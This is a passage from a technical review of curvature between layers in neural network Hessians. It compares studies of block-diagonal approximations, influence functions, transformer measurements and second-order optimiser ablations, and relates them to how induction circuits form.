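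The analogy is limited because queries and keys belong to the same layer, so this block would fall inside a diagonal block. A block-diagonal approximation of the full Hessian would keep it, and only a Gauss-Newton approximation would lose it. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh also measured the combined effect of the softmax and the query-key product, and say they cannot separate the two. The attention model's error fell only from 0.99 to 0.57, while the fully connected control's fell from 0.92 to 0.03, and the residual part grows with the error. The researchers therefore do not claim that the ratio stays high throughout training, or that it would remain high if both models were equally accurate.

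The same general cautions apply to all of these results. Measurements of untrained networks depend on the initialisation scheme and the task as well as the architecture. The corrected paper checks the saved results against the code but does not rerun the experiments, and it does not cover full transformers.

### The off-block share and the cost of dropping it

Hong and colleagues studied weight blocks, which are closer to what an optimiser discards, but only their Gauss-Newton part. They trained small networks with a smooth activation (tanh) on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They varied the training length (10, 100 or 1,000 epochs), the depth (1, 4 or 8 layers) and the width (32, 64 or 128 units). The sweeps over training length and depth used layers of 16 units.

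The measured off-block share of the Gauss-Newton matrix fell slightly with longer training, rose strongly with depth and rose gradually with width. The rise with depth contrasts with the common belief that classification networks have nearly block-diagonal curvature.

Part of that rise is expected because the share grows with the number of layers even if every pair of layers stays equally coupled. If depth counts hidden layers, the networks have two, five and nine weight matrices. With equal diagonal norms and a constant coupling of 0.3, their shares would be 0.29, 0.51 and 0.65. The trend therefore does not establish that individual pairs become more strongly coupled.

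The study's main purpose was to test whether the discarded curvature matters for influence functions, which estimate how removing a training example would change a trained model's predictions. Removing example m from a training set of N examples shifts the weights by approximately H⁻¹g_m/N, where g_m is the gradient of the loss on that example. The estimated change in a prediction is the dot product of this shift with the gradient of that prediction. Approximating H changes the estimate because the formula uses H⁻¹.

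The two-weight network shows how ignoring cross-layer curvature can distort the result. At a = b = 1, all four entries of its Gauss-Newton matrix are 1. For an example whose gradient is (1, 1), the pseudo-inverse (the inverse restricted to directions with nonzero curvature) gives the shift (½, ½), while the block-diagonal approximation gives (1, 1). The approximation doubles the shift because it counts the same change in output once for each layer. Doubling every estimate would not change the ranking of examples, but an error whose size varies between examples can.

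Hong and colleagues tested this against actual retraining. For each setting they drew 100 random halves of the training data, trained 50 models on each half with different seeds, and recorded the average outcome on held-out images. They then computed the rank correlation between these outcomes and the influence estimates. Starting from the exact Hessian, they introduced the usual approximations one at a time:

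1. They replaced the Hessian with its Gauss-Newton part.
2. They set the cross-layer blocks of that part to zero.
3. They replaced each diagonal block with EK-FAC, which combines two smaller matrices and corrects the scale along each of the resulting directions.
4. They removed that correction, which leaves K-FAC.

The table shows how much the second step contributed to the total loss of rank correlation between the exact Hessian and K-FAC, and the step's share of the total approximation error. This error measures how much the exact Hessian times the approximate inverse differs from the identity when applied to training gradients.

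| Layers | Width | Epochs | Share of approximation error | Share of lost correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 10 | 7% | 13% |
| 8 | 16 | 100 | 13% | 26% |
| 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 4 | 16 | 100 | 9% | 25% |
| 1 | 16 | 100 | 7% | 9% |
| 1 | 32 | 100 | 20% | 47% |
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 22% | 25% |
| 1 | 128 | 100 | 20% | 43% |

In every setting, dropping the cross-layer blocks accounted for a larger share of the lost correlation than of the approximation error. At 1,000 epochs, it caused 47% of the lost correlation and 8% of the error.

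Over training, the second step's share of the lost correlation rose from 13% to 47%, while the off-block share fell slightly. The total lost correlation also changed. Hong and colleagues report that the differences between the methods narrowed near convergence, so 47% of the later total may be less than 13% of the earlier one. The first step's share fell from 72% at 10 epochs to 5% at 1,000. Early in training, the most useful curvature was in the residual part, which the off-block share leaves out and which can also couple layers.

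The cost also does not track cross-layer curvature closely across designs. It rose from 9% to 25% between one layer and four, as expected from the off-block share, but in one-layer networks it rose from 9% to 47% when the width doubled from 16 to 32. Hong and colleagues say their confidence intervals are not negligible, especially for deep networks and early training. They used a pseudo-inverse that ignored all eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude and did not test other thresholds. They also say their results may not carry over to transformers, whose attention, embeddings and shared weights give them a different curvature structure.

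### Cross-entropy and the number of classes

One explanation for near-block-diagonal Hessians goes back to Collobert (2004). He studied a network with one hidden layer, two classes and the cross-entropy loss. The Hessian block that couples the input weights w_i and w_j of two hidden units contains the term

p(1 − p) v_i v_j σ′(w_i·x) σ′(w_j·x) xxᵀ,

where p is the probability of the correct class, v_i and v_j are the units' output weights, and σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Training pushes p towards 1, so p(1 − p) goes to zero and the coupling disappears. The squared loss has no such factor, and Collobert did not observe the structure with it.

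Dong and colleagues object that the factor p(1 − p) also multiplies the diagonal blocks, so it shrinks both kinds of block and cannot make one small relative to the other. They also found near-block-diagonal structure in untrained networks, where training had not yet changed p. They argue that the number of classes is a more important cause, and that Collobert missed the structure under the squared loss because he used only two classes.

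Their blocks are smaller than those in the other two studies. Each diagonal block holds the weights of a single neuron, and most of the off-diagonal blocks they analyse couple two neurons in the same layer. A Hessian can be nearly block-diagonal in this sense and still have large blocks between layers.

**The static force.** Dong and colleagues use this name for an effect of the architecture that keeps the coupling between neurons in the same layer small, both before and during training. In a linear classifier with C classes and the cross-entropy loss, the block for class i is the average of p_i(1 − p_i)xxᵀ, and the block between classes i and j is the average of −p_i p_j xxᵀ. An untrained model gives every class a probability of about 1/C, so the ratio of the two is about

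(1/C²) / ((1/C)(1 − 1/C)) = 1/(C − 1).

Under the squared loss, the coupling between two hidden units i and j contains the sum of v_ci v_cj over all C classes, where v_ci is the weight from unit i to class c. Each unit's own block contains the sum of v_ci². If the weights are independent and random, each product v_ci v_cj is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the typical size of their sum grows as √C, while the sum of squares grows as C. The ratio of the first sum to the second therefore falls as 1/√C.

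Dong and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier with the cross-entropy loss, the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal norms falls as 1/C, where C is the number of classes. In a network with one hidden layer, it falls as 1/√C for the hidden-layer weights under both the cross-entropy and squared losses, and as 1/C for the output weights under cross-entropy. Under the squared loss, the output weights of different classes are not coupled. The theorems assume random Gaussian inputs, random weights, and an input dimension and number of examples that both go to infinity in a fixed ratio. When the input dimension equals the number of examples, the ratio of norms is about 1.5/C for the linear classifier and 0.65/√C for the hidden layer under the squared loss, or 0.003 and 0.03 with 500 classes.

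The theorems do not cover blocks between the hidden layer and the output layer. Hong and colleagues say the result justifies block-diagonal curvature in models with many classes, such as language models, but note that deeper networks need further study. The theorems do not justify dividing the blocks by layer, because coupling between neurons in one layer already lies inside that layer's diagonal block.

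Dong and colleagues studied the cross-layer blocks in a network with 500 random inputs, 8 hidden ReLU units and 500 classes. Each of the two layers has 4,000 weights, so the cross-layer blocks fill half of the Hessian. In their earlier experiment with CIFAR-100 images, those blocks made up only about 6% of the matrix and were easy to overlook.

They plotted the absolute values of the Hessian's entries as images at successive stages of training. With cross-entropy, the cross-layer blocks of the untrained network had regular stripes, which vanished during training, while the neuron blocks within each layer remained clearly visible. With the squared loss, there were no stripes at any stage, and they conjecture that the static force suppresses the cross-layer blocks with this loss.

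Their explanation of the stripes follows from the second derivatives. For one example x, the block that couples hidden unit i with the output weights of class j has two parts:

Residual part: r_j 1(w_i·x > 0) x, in the column of hidden unit i only

Gauss-Newton part: p_j (v_ji − v̄_i) 1(w_i·x > 0) x hᵀ

Here r_j is the prediction error for class j, 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, h is the vector of hidden activations, and v̄_i is the average of v_ci over classes, weighted by their probabilities. The residual part is proportional to the prediction error and has a single nonzero column, which produces a stripe. As the network learns to predict its training examples, the errors go to zero and the stripes disappear.

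The formula that Dong and colleagues give contains only this single column and omits the Gauss-Newton part. (It also sums the errors of all classes, which appears to be a mistake, since direct differentiation leaves only the error for class j.) The dynamic force they describe is therefore a fading of the residual part, which agrees with the fall in the residual share that Hong and colleagues measured over training and with the falling ratios reported by Bolshim and Kugaevskikh.

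### Why the trends differ

The table compares the measurements.

| Study | Derivatives taken with respect to | Part of the Hessian | Divided by | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolshim and Kugaevskikh, block norm | Layer outputs | Full | Nothing | Rises about tenfold |
| Bolshim and Kugaevskikh, normalised coupling | Layer outputs | Full | Geometric mean of the two diagonal norms | Rises in plain networks, falls in residual ones |
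| Hong and colleagues, off-block share | Weights | Gauss-Newton | Norm of the whole Gauss-Newton matrix | Falls slightly |
| Dong and colleagues, images of the entries | Weights | Full | Nothing | Stripes vanish under cross-entropy |

A version of the two-weight example with a cross-entropy loss shows how such results can occur together in one network. Let the output ab be the logit of the correct class in a two-class problem, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−ab)) and the loss is −log p. Each diagonal entry of the Hessian is p(1 − p) times the square of the other weight. The cross entry is the sum of a Gauss-Newton part, p(1 − p)ab, and a residual part, −(1 − p). The table shows the case a = b as training increases both weights.

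| ab | Loss | Each diagonal entry | Residual part | Cross entry | Normalised coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | undefined |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.20 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.21 | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.033 | −0.007 | 0.027 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00045 | −0.00005 | 0.00041 | 0.90 |

The absolute cross-layer coupling falls from 0.5 to almost zero, while the normalised coupling rises from 0.37 to 0.90 over the last four rows. The off-block share of the Gauss-Newton matrix stays at 0.71 in every row after the first. Because the three measures follow different trends, none can replace the others.

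The example also shows a gap in the explanation of the dynamic force. As p approaches 1, the residual part and the diagonal entries both shrink in proportion to 1 − p, so vanishing errors alone cannot make the residual part small relative to the diagonal. Dong and colleagues make the same argument against Collobert. In the example, the relative size of the residual part is 1/(p·ab), which falls because the weights grow. Growing weights may also explain why the stripes faded in Dong and colleagues' network while the neuron blocks remained visible.

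How well the network fits its data can also determine whether raw norms rise or fall. In the table, each diagonal entry rises from 0 to 0.21 and then shrinks as the predictions become certain. Dong and colleagues trained until convergence, whereas the fully connected networks of Bolshim and Kugaevskikh reached only about 50% accuracy on test images, so many of their predictions were probably still uncertain and the curvature at the output still substantial.

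The loss function also matters, because the output curvature of the squared loss does not shrink with the errors. In the fully connected control for the attention model, the error fell from 0.92 to 0.03, while the norm of the block between two layers grew from 0.035 to 0.36.

The example cannot explain the slight fall in the off-block share, because the share is constant with one output and equal weights. With several outputs, the share can fall if different layers come to affect different outputs. It can also fall if the curvature concentrates in one layer. Hong and colleagues did not distinguish between these possibilities. Activation blocks can also change differently from weight blocks, because converting between them involves terms that depend on activation size and the loss gradient.

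### What checkpoints at the start, middle and end miss

Transitions are short. If one takes 5% of a training run, a single checkpoint at the midpoint will probably miss it, and checkpoints at the start and end are meant to fall outside it. In the three-parameter induction model from the previous calculations, the cross entry between the two attention layers has a magnitude of 0.0047 at the start of the plateau, 0.017 near its end (α = 1) and 0.025 after the circuit has formed (α = 5). A researcher who measured only at these three points would see what looks like steady growth and miss the change of sign and the much larger values in between.

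Averaging five seeds at fixed times doesn't solve the problem, because it blurs any transition that starts at a different step in each run. The midpoint may come before the transition in one run and after it in another.

The measurements of Hong and colleagues are even less suited to finding a transition. The earliest was taken after 10 epochs, or about 500 weight updates, so they miss anything that happened before then. Hong and colleagues also lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve. If each training length had its own schedule, the networks trained for 10, 100 and 1,000 epochs cannot be treated as three points in one run. Dong and colleagues have more closely spaced images, but their network has no attention heads and its inputs are random noise.

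Measurements at more checkpoints would also need control pairs of heads that do not compose. The raw norms in the image classifiers rose about tenfold over training, though no circuit was in question there, so a tenfold rise in the norm for two transformer heads would by itself be weak evidence that they form a circuit.

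## Measurements in transformers and language models

An induction circuit needs attention heads in two different layers, which none of the networks in the previous section had. Studies of transformers are more relevant, but some of the evidence that researchers cite for nearly block-diagonal Hessians in transformers comes from other kinds of network, and one set of figures from a language model describes single Hessian entries instead of whole blocks.

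### Spectra of whole models and single matrices

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, asked why plain stochastic gradient descent trains transformers much worse than Adam does, although the two perform about equally well on convolutional image networks. They estimated the Hessian's spectrum, the distribution of its eigenvalues, for several transformers, the largest being GPT-2 with 125 million weights. They then did the same for each diagonal block. Each block corresponds to a single weight matrix, so even the query and key matrices of one attention layer belong to different blocks.

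The spectra of the full Hessians were similar in transformers and convolutional networks, but the spectra of the diagonal blocks were not. The average distance between the spectra of two blocks was about 0.1 in the convolutional networks and 83 in GPT-2 at initialisation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single learning rate works poorly when blocks differ this much, and that Adam works better because it adjusts the step for each weight.

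Zhang and colleagues study the diagonal blocks partly because they take it as established, from Collobert's 2004 analysis, that neural network Hessians are nearly block-diagonal. Their own check used a fully connected network with 8 neurons, whose Hessian looked nearly block-diagonal at several stages of training. Collobert's explanation concerns neurons within one layer and doesn't address blocks between layers. The theory that Zhang and colleagues develop assumes an exactly block-diagonal Hessian, so it cannot test the assumption either.

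The method Zhang and colleagues used could measure cross-layer curvature. In any symmetric matrix, the squares of the eigenvalues add up to the squares of the entries. Subtracting the diagonal blocks' sum of squared eigenvalues from the full Hessian's therefore gives the sum of the squared entries outside those blocks. In the two-weight example at a = b = 0, the eigenvalues 1 and −1 give a sum of 2. The diagonal entries are zero, so the whole sum comes from the two copies of the cross entry −1. The published curves do not allow this calculation, because Zhang and colleagues divided each plotted spectrum by its tenth-largest eigenvalue, which removes the scale. The calculation also requires spectra for whole layers, because otherwise the remainder would include coupling between matrices in the same layer.

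The full Hessian spectrum was roughly symmetric around zero at initialisation, and most of the negative eigenvalues disappeared during training. If a two-layer network's Hessian had only cross-layer blocks, its spectrum would be exactly symmetric, because every eigenvalue would come with its negative. One would therefore expect the observed pattern if the residual part of the cross-layer blocks dominated at first and then faded. But a transformer's diagonal blocks can also have negative eigenvalues, and the spectrum doesn't show which blocks the negative eigenvalues come from. The convolutional networks showed the same change, so it is not a sign of attention heads starting to compose.

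### Attention and feed-forward weights in one layer

*Closing the Curvature Gap* (Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact Hessian of one complete transformer layer. The layer has one attention head and a ReLU feed-forward network, each followed by layer normalisation. Its five weight matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V, W₁ and W₂ form 25 Hessian blocks, 15 of them distinct because the Hessian is symmetric. All 25 lie inside a single diagonal block when weights are grouped by transformer layer. But the six distinct blocks that pair an attention matrix with a feed-forward matrix couple two components that act one after the other, as K-composition does.

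In the column notation of the earlier sections, the feed-forward network turns a stream vector y into W₂DW₁y, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active hidden unit and 0 elsewhere. Suppose that a change in the attention weights moves y by Δy. The interaction terms are then

W₁ with attention: W₂ D ΔW₁ Δy

W₂ with attention: ΔW₂ D W₁ Δy

The term for W₁ resembles the coupling between W_K and W_O′. It does not contain W₁, so it can be large before the feed-forward network has learned to read the attention head's output, provided that W₂ already passes some signal on. The term for W₂ can be large only if W₁ already reads that output.

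The final layer normalisation adds a second contribution to the residual part for any two weights that move the stream, whether or not one component reads the other's output. For example, suppose that two heads write the amounts a and b into the same direction of a stream whose other coordinate is 1, and that normalisation divides the vector (a + b, 1) by its length. The first coordinate becomes s/√(1 + s²) with s = a + b, and its mixed derivative with respect to a and b is −3s/(1 + s²)^(5/2). This is −0.53 at s = 1, and it would be 0 without normalisation. In most real transformers, two heads in different layers can therefore have a nonzero residual part without composing, so control pairs of heads are even more important than in a model without normalisation.

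Petrov and colleagues checked their formulas against automatic differentiation and found a relative error of about 0.0000002 for the full layer, although they took the softmax's second derivatives from automatic differentiation. They also plotted the Hessian of a small classifier for MNIST images of handwritten digits, which cuts each image into patches, passes them through one transformer layer and averages the results. At initialisation, the blocks that involve W_V stood out against the fainter entries from the feed-forward network. After training, the entries were larger overall, and the diagonal block of W_V still dominated.

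Petrov and colleagues do not quantify the attention–feed-forward blocks, so we cannot tell from the plots whether this coupling grew faster than the rest. The classifier had only one attention layer, so it could not have formed an induction circuit in any case.

Ormaniec and colleagues report a similar imbalance in a one-layer GPT-2-type model at initialisation, where the entries in the query matrix's block were much smaller than those in the value matrix's block. This affects how we should judge a cross-layer block, because K-composition couples the later head's queries and keys to the earlier head's values and outputs. Suppose a weight in the earlier head's W_V′ has curvature 1, a weight in the later head's W_K has curvature 0.0001, and their cross entry is 0.02. The cross entry is twice the geometric mean of the two diagonal entries (0.01), so the loss curves downward in some combination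 of the two weights. Yet the coupling would look negligible next to the largest curvature in the model, which is at least fifty times larger.

### Entry sizes in Qwen2.5-1.5B

In *CommuteProp*, Chen, Luo and Liu (2026) measured curvature between groups of layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 28 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. Their method speeds up fine-tuning when a client wants to keep its data private. By default the client holds the first three and the last three layers, and a server holds the 22 in between. Neither side waits for the other, so each group of layers updates its weights using activations and gradients that may be several steps old.

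The old signals introduce an error into the gradient. Chen and colleagues bound the error for group l by

ητG Σ_{j≠l} H_lj,

where η is the learning rate, τ the delay in steps, G a bound on the size of the gradient, and H_lj a bound on the spectral norm of the Hessian block between groups l and j. The method is safe if these norms are small. For evidence that they are, Chen and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues and Dong and colleagues as having found cross-block norms in transformers that are orders of magnitude below those within blocks. Neither source supports this for layers, because the near-block-diagonal structure that both describe separates single neurons.

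Chen and colleagues also provide evidence of their own, in the form of statistics on the entries of Qwen2.5-1.5B's Hessian.

| Size of entries | Within groups | Between groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.0149 | 0.0077 | 0.39 |
| 99th percentile | 0.0061 | 0.00031 | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.000041 | 0.0000028 | 0.07 |

(The figures for the maximum do not agree, since 0.0077 divided by 0.0149 is 0.52, so one of the digits is probably wrong.)

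The ratios compare groups of layers, not single layers. If every layer has the same number of weights, the 3/22/3 split puts 502 of the 784 ordered pairs of layers within groups, and only 28 of these pair a layer with itself. About 94% of the within-group entries therefore couple different layers. The curvature between the two heads of a circuit would count as within-group if both heads were in the server's 22 layers, so the ratios cannot be used to compare same-layer entries with cross-layer ones.

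Chen and colleagues do not state which entries they sampled, how many, on what text or at what stage of fine-tuning. The sample size matters most for the maximum, which tends to rise as a sample grows. In the reported figures, the largest between-group entry is about 25 times the between-group 99th percentile, while the same ratio within groups is only two or three. Large between-group entries therefore exist but are rare.

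They attribute the weak interaction between groups to skip connections. The ResNet-18 measurements of Bolshim and Kugaevskikh suggest the opposite, although they concern activation blocks, not weight blocks.

The fine-tuning results give indirect evidence about the curvature. With a delay of 16 steps, the model classified emotions in short texts with 90.9% accuracy, against 91.2% for ordinary training. The gap was larger for classifying relations in scientific abstracts, where the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 67.2 against 72.9. Shorter delays and lower learning rates brought the loss curves closer to those of ordinary training, as the bound predicts.

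However, the error depends on the curvature multiplied by the distance the weights move, and at a learning rate of 0.00002 they move little. The bound also omits part of the error. Suppose that in the two-weight example one group holds a and the other holds b. The old signal sent back to a's group is −b′(1 − a′b′), where primes mark old values. To first order, the error in the gradient for a is then

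b²(a − a′) + (2ab − 1)(b − b′).

The first term is a's curvature times a's movement, and the second is the cross entry times b's movement. Chen and colleagues keep only the second kind of term because they treat a group's own weights as fully up to date. But the old signal also depends on the old value of a, so successful training with delays is evidence that both terms are small during gentle fine-tuning. This evidence does not isolate the cross-layer coupling, and it comes from a pre-trained model whose induction heads probably formed long before fine-tuning.

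### Why small entries can make a strong block

Chen and colleagues' bound requires the spectral norm of each block, which they say takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. They use the sizes of entries instead, but the largest entry constrains the spectral norm only loosely.

If every entry of a p × p block equals e, the block's spectral norm is pe. Multiplying the block by the unit vector whose entries are all 1/√p gives a vector whose entries are all p · e/√p = e√p. That vector has length √p · e√p = pe, and no unit vector gives a longer result. With p = 2,048, the number of weights in one head matrix of the small transformer described earlier, the norm is 2,048 times the size of any entry.

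If the entries have the same size but random signs, their contributions mostly cancel, so the spectral norm is about 2√p · e, or 91e for the same p. The Frobenius norm is 2,048e in both cases. Statistics on entry sizes therefore cannot distinguish a block that acts strongly in one direction from one that acts weakly in many.

The comparison with the diagonal blocks has the same weakness, because the ratio of entries equals the ratio of norms only when the blocks have the same structure. Suppose that each of two layers has a diagonal block with d on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and that every entry of the 2,048 × 2,048 cross-layer block is d/20, which matches the ratio at the 99th percentile in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The cross-layer block has spectral norm 2,048 · d/20, or about 102d, while each diagonal block has norm d. The lowest eigenvalue of the whole matrix is about −101d, but the block-diagonal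 approximation has no negative eigenvalues. If every entry of the diagonal blocks were instead d, their norms would be 2,048d and the cross-layer block would be twenty times weaker.

Petrov and colleagues note that, in general, the spectral norm of a block with p rows and q columns lies between its largest entry and √(pq) times that entry. If Qwen2.5-1.5B's weights are spread evenly over its layers, three layers hold about 160 million weights and 22 layers about 1.2 billion. With a largest entry of 0.0077, the block linking these two groups of layers then has a norm between 0.0077 and roughly 3 million.

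Entry statistics are also a poor way to detect K-composition. The K-composition term couples W_K and W_O′ only within the same stream dimension, so in a model with a 128-dimensional stream, at most one in 128 of its entries (0.8%) is nonzero. Its median and 99th percentile are therefore zero, however strong the coupling. Only the maximum would reflect the coupling, and only if the sample included the right entries.

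In a model with 1.5 billion weights, a random sample of a million Hessian entries would very probably miss the block that couples a single pair of heads. The full Hessian has about 2 × 10¹⁸ entries. If W_K in one head and W_O′ in the other have 50,000 weights each, their block and its transpose together contain 5 billion entries, or about one in 450 million. A few strongly coupled pairs of heads could produce the long tail of between-group entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but so could many other structures.

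Individual Hessian entries are useful evidence when they all come from the block for one pair of heads. The mean square of randomly chosen entries, multiplied by the number of entries in the block, estimates the squared Frobenius norm. Percentiles are not enough to compute this estimate, which would be noisy if most entries were zero. In a p × q block, the largest absolute value of any entry, multiplied by √(pq), is an upper bound on the spectral norm and could in principle rule out a strong coupling. For a 2,048 × 2,048 block, showing a spectral norm below 0.01 this way would require all 4 million entries to be smaller than about 0.000005 in absolute value. Computing them all takes 2,048 Hessian-vector products, whereas power iteration usually estimates the spectral norm in a few dozen.

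## What happens when cross-layer curvature is discarded

To measure how much training depends on cross-layer blocks, researchers can train a model with an optimiser that uses every block of the curvature matrix, train it again with the cross-layer blocks set to zero, and compare the two runs. The size of a block does not measure this dependence. Several groups have tried versions of this ablation, and the largest used language models with twelve layers.

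### Full and layerwise Gauss-Newton updates

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, asked how much faster a language model could train if its optimiser used precise curvature instead of a cheap approximation. They trained transformers with 45 million and 150 million weights on C4, a collection of web text. Their optimiser changes the weights by

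d = −G⁻¹g,

where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix and g is the gradient. For the larger model, G has more than 10¹⁶ entries, so Abreu and colleagues find d without computing G. They replace the network with its linear approximation around the current weights, so that a change d moves the outputs by Jd, where J is the Jacobian for all the weights. They also replace the loss with its quadratic approximation. With r and S as before, the change in the loss is the average over the data of

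r·Jd + ½ (Jd)ᵀS(Jd).

The gradient of this expression with respect to d is g + Gd, which is zero exactly at d = −G⁻¹g. Each update therefore has three steps:

1. Linearise the network around the current weights.
2. Minimise the quadratic expression with many small steps of Muon, an optimiser that moves each weight matrix by a nearly orthogonal matrix. Each step uses 128 new sequences of 1,024 tokens.
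3. Compute the true loss after several fractions of the resulting change, and keep the best fraction. This is a line search.

With 240 million tokens per update, the second step takes about 1,800 Muon steps, and the network stays linearised throughout.

The layerwise version linearises the network in one layer's weights at a time, holding the other layers fixed. For layer l, it minimises the same expression with J_l d_l in place of Jd, which gives d_l = −G_ll⁻¹g_l. This is the full update with all cross-layer blocks of G set to zero. It then merges the layers' changes and runs one line search over all of them. The gradient is the same in both versions.

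The layerwise update counts the same change in output once per layer, as block-diagonal influence estimates do. In the two-weight example at a = b = 0.5, the output is 0.25 and the target is 1. The full update, which is the smallest weight change that closes this gap in the linearised network, raises each weight by 0.75. The layerwise update raises each by 1.5, twice as much. The full update lowers the loss from 0.28 to 0.16, while the layerwise update raises it to 4.5.

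If twelve layers all move the outputs in the same way, the layerwise step is twelve times too long. Abreu and colleagues used a line search that tried fractions of the step from 1 down to 1/4 for the full method, but they had to extend the range to about 1/23 before the layerwise version trained stably. The line search partly compensates for the missing cross-layer curvature because it scales all layers together and evaluates the true loss, which lets it correct the length of the joint step but not its direction.

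### Results with 150 million weights

Abreu and colleagues started all runs from a checkpoint trained with AdamW on 5% of a budget of 3 billion tokens. They first compared the final loss after the whole budget. They ran the layerwise version only at the three largest batch sizes (12, 40 and 120 million tokens per update) and reused the hyperparameters that had worked best for the full method. The layerwise version reached a loss comparable to the full method's at batches of up to 40 million tokens, where the budget allows only about 70 updates.

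They then counted the updates each method needed to reach a validation loss of 3.25. They used batches large enough that increasing them would not reduce the count much further.

| Method | Tokens per update | Updates to reach 3.25 | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |

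The layerwise version took 1.4 times as many updates as the full one. Abreu and colleagues report that SOAP needed 3.4 times as many updates as the layerwise version, but their counts of 292 for SOAP and 78 for the layerwise version give a ratio of 3.7.

The optimiser SOAP runs AdamW in a rotated coordinate system, which it derives for each weight matrix from running sums of gradient products. Like the layerwise version, SOAP ignores curvature between layers, so the difference between the two shows how much SOAP loses by approximating the curvature within layers. The full method needs 238 fewer updates than SOAP, and the layerwise version needs 214 fewer, which is 90% of the full method's reduction.

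The factor of 1.4 could be too high or too low. The layerwise version processed half as many tokens per update and used hyperparameters chosen for the full method, so a fairer comparison might narrow the gap. But Abreu and colleagues suspect that their Muon steps do not reach the exact minimum of the quadratic expression, and a more accurate solution might help the full method more than the layerwise one. Dropping the cross-layer blocks did not save any computation. In the runs with a fixed budget, the layerwise version took three to seven days on four GPUs, while the full method took one to three.

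### Smaller networks

Wolinski reached the opposite conclusion in two image classifiers. His optimiser treats each layer's weights and each layer's biases as separate groups and computes their step sizes η by solving H̄η = ḡ, where H̄ is his layer-by-layer interaction matrix and ḡ_i = u_i·g_i is the slope of the loss along group i's part of the update direction. A correction based on third derivatives keeps the steps from becoming too long. He set the off-diagonal entries of H̄ to zero and trained LeNet (a small convolutional network) and a variant of the deeper VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. Over a range of hyperparameters, the version without interactions trained worse or less stably, and training the VGG variant diverged at once in one setting.

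Overshooting could explain this result too. Suppose every entry of H̄ and ḡ is 1. If the step sizes add up to s, the loss falls by s − ½s², which is largest at s = 1. Without the off-diagonal entries, each group takes a step of 1, so the loss doesn't change with two groups and rises by 1.5 with three. Wolinski's optimiser multiplies its steps by a base rate that it lowers only when the loss stalls, so it lacks the line search that made the layerwise version work in the language models.

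Wolinski's ablation has one advantage over the larger experiment, which is that H̄ comes from the exact Hessian and so includes the residual part. But it is much coarser, because the cross-layer curvature affects only one number per group, and some of the entries he removed couple the weights and biases of the same layer. Wolinski calls the method a proof of concept. It matched the training loss of Adam and K-FAC in three of four tasks but was sometimes slow or unstable.

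Wolinski also examined H̄ in a network of 100 fully connected layers, split into five segments. Before training, even the first and last segments interacted. After several epochs, the long-range interactions seemed to vanish, and only neighbouring segments remained coupled. In LeNet and the VGG variant, he found the block-diagonal approximation very rough for H̄ but more reasonable for its inverse. Martens and Grosse made a similar claim about the Fisher matrix. Second-order optimisers use the inverse, so discarding the cross-layer blocks can do little harm even when those blocks are large.

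In an older experiment, removing curvature between groups of layers improved training. Hessian-free optimisation solves Gd = −g with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of G with vectors. *Block-diagonal Hessian-free Optimization for Training Neural Networks* compares it with a version that solves a separate problem for each group of layers, ignoring curvature between groups. The grouped version trained better on all three networks tested: an autoencoder for images of digits, a three-layer recurrent network, and a small convolutional network with skip connections. It also worked better when curvature was estimated from few examples.

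This is not good evidence that cross-layer curvature is useless, for two reasons. First, the groups were coarse. The autoencoder's eight weight matrices were split into two groups, so the ablation removed only 32 of its 56 cross-layer blocks. Second, both versions stopped after the same maximum number of conjugate gradient steps, 30 or 100 depending on the network. A smaller problem gets closer to its solution in that many steps, so the grouped version may have done better because it solved an easier problem more accurately.

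*Two-Level K-FAC Preconditioning for Deep Learning* (Tselepidis, Kohler and Orvieto, 2020) adds cross-layer curvature to the block-diagonal version of K-FAC, which lacks it. For each pair of layers, the method sums all the entries of the corresponding block of the approximate Fisher matrix, which gives one number per pair. It then inverts the resulting small matrix and uses it to compute one number per layer, which it adds to the update of every weight in that layer.

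With this correction, a linear network with 64 hidden layers trained clearly faster than with K-FAC alone. The gain was much smaller in a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Tselepidis and colleagues suggest that this network may have been too large for an easy task. They leave open how attention and residual connections change the dependence between layers.

Summing a block's entries can lose most of the information in the block. The block with rows (2, −2) and (−1, 0) from the earlier probing example has norm 3, but its entries sum to −1. The formula also changes the update when no correction is needed. If each layer has one weight and the cross-layer entries are all zero, K-FAC's step is already right for its matrix, but the correction doubles it.

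Koroko, Anciaux-Sedrakian and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Comparison of Two-Level KFAC Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks*, also object that the formula is inconsistent and the favourable test case too simple. They designed several corrections without the inconsistency, tried them on more networks, and found no real improvement over K-FAC. They conclude that it is safe to discard the off-diagonal blocks of the Fisher matrix. They also cite Benzing's experiments, in which K-FAC trained networks better than the exact natural gradient, which uses the whole Fisher matrix. Benzing attributes this to K-FAC behaving like a first-order method. If he is right, K-FAC's success is weak evidence about curvature, either within layers or between them.

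### From training speed to circuits

Together, the ablations suggest that dropping the cross-layer part of the Gauss-Newton matrix reduces a language model's average training speed only slightly, as long as something else controls the step length. The influence-function ablation by Hong and colleagues showed that dropping it can have drawbacks besides slower training. It is much harder to draw conclusions from the ablations about how circuits form.

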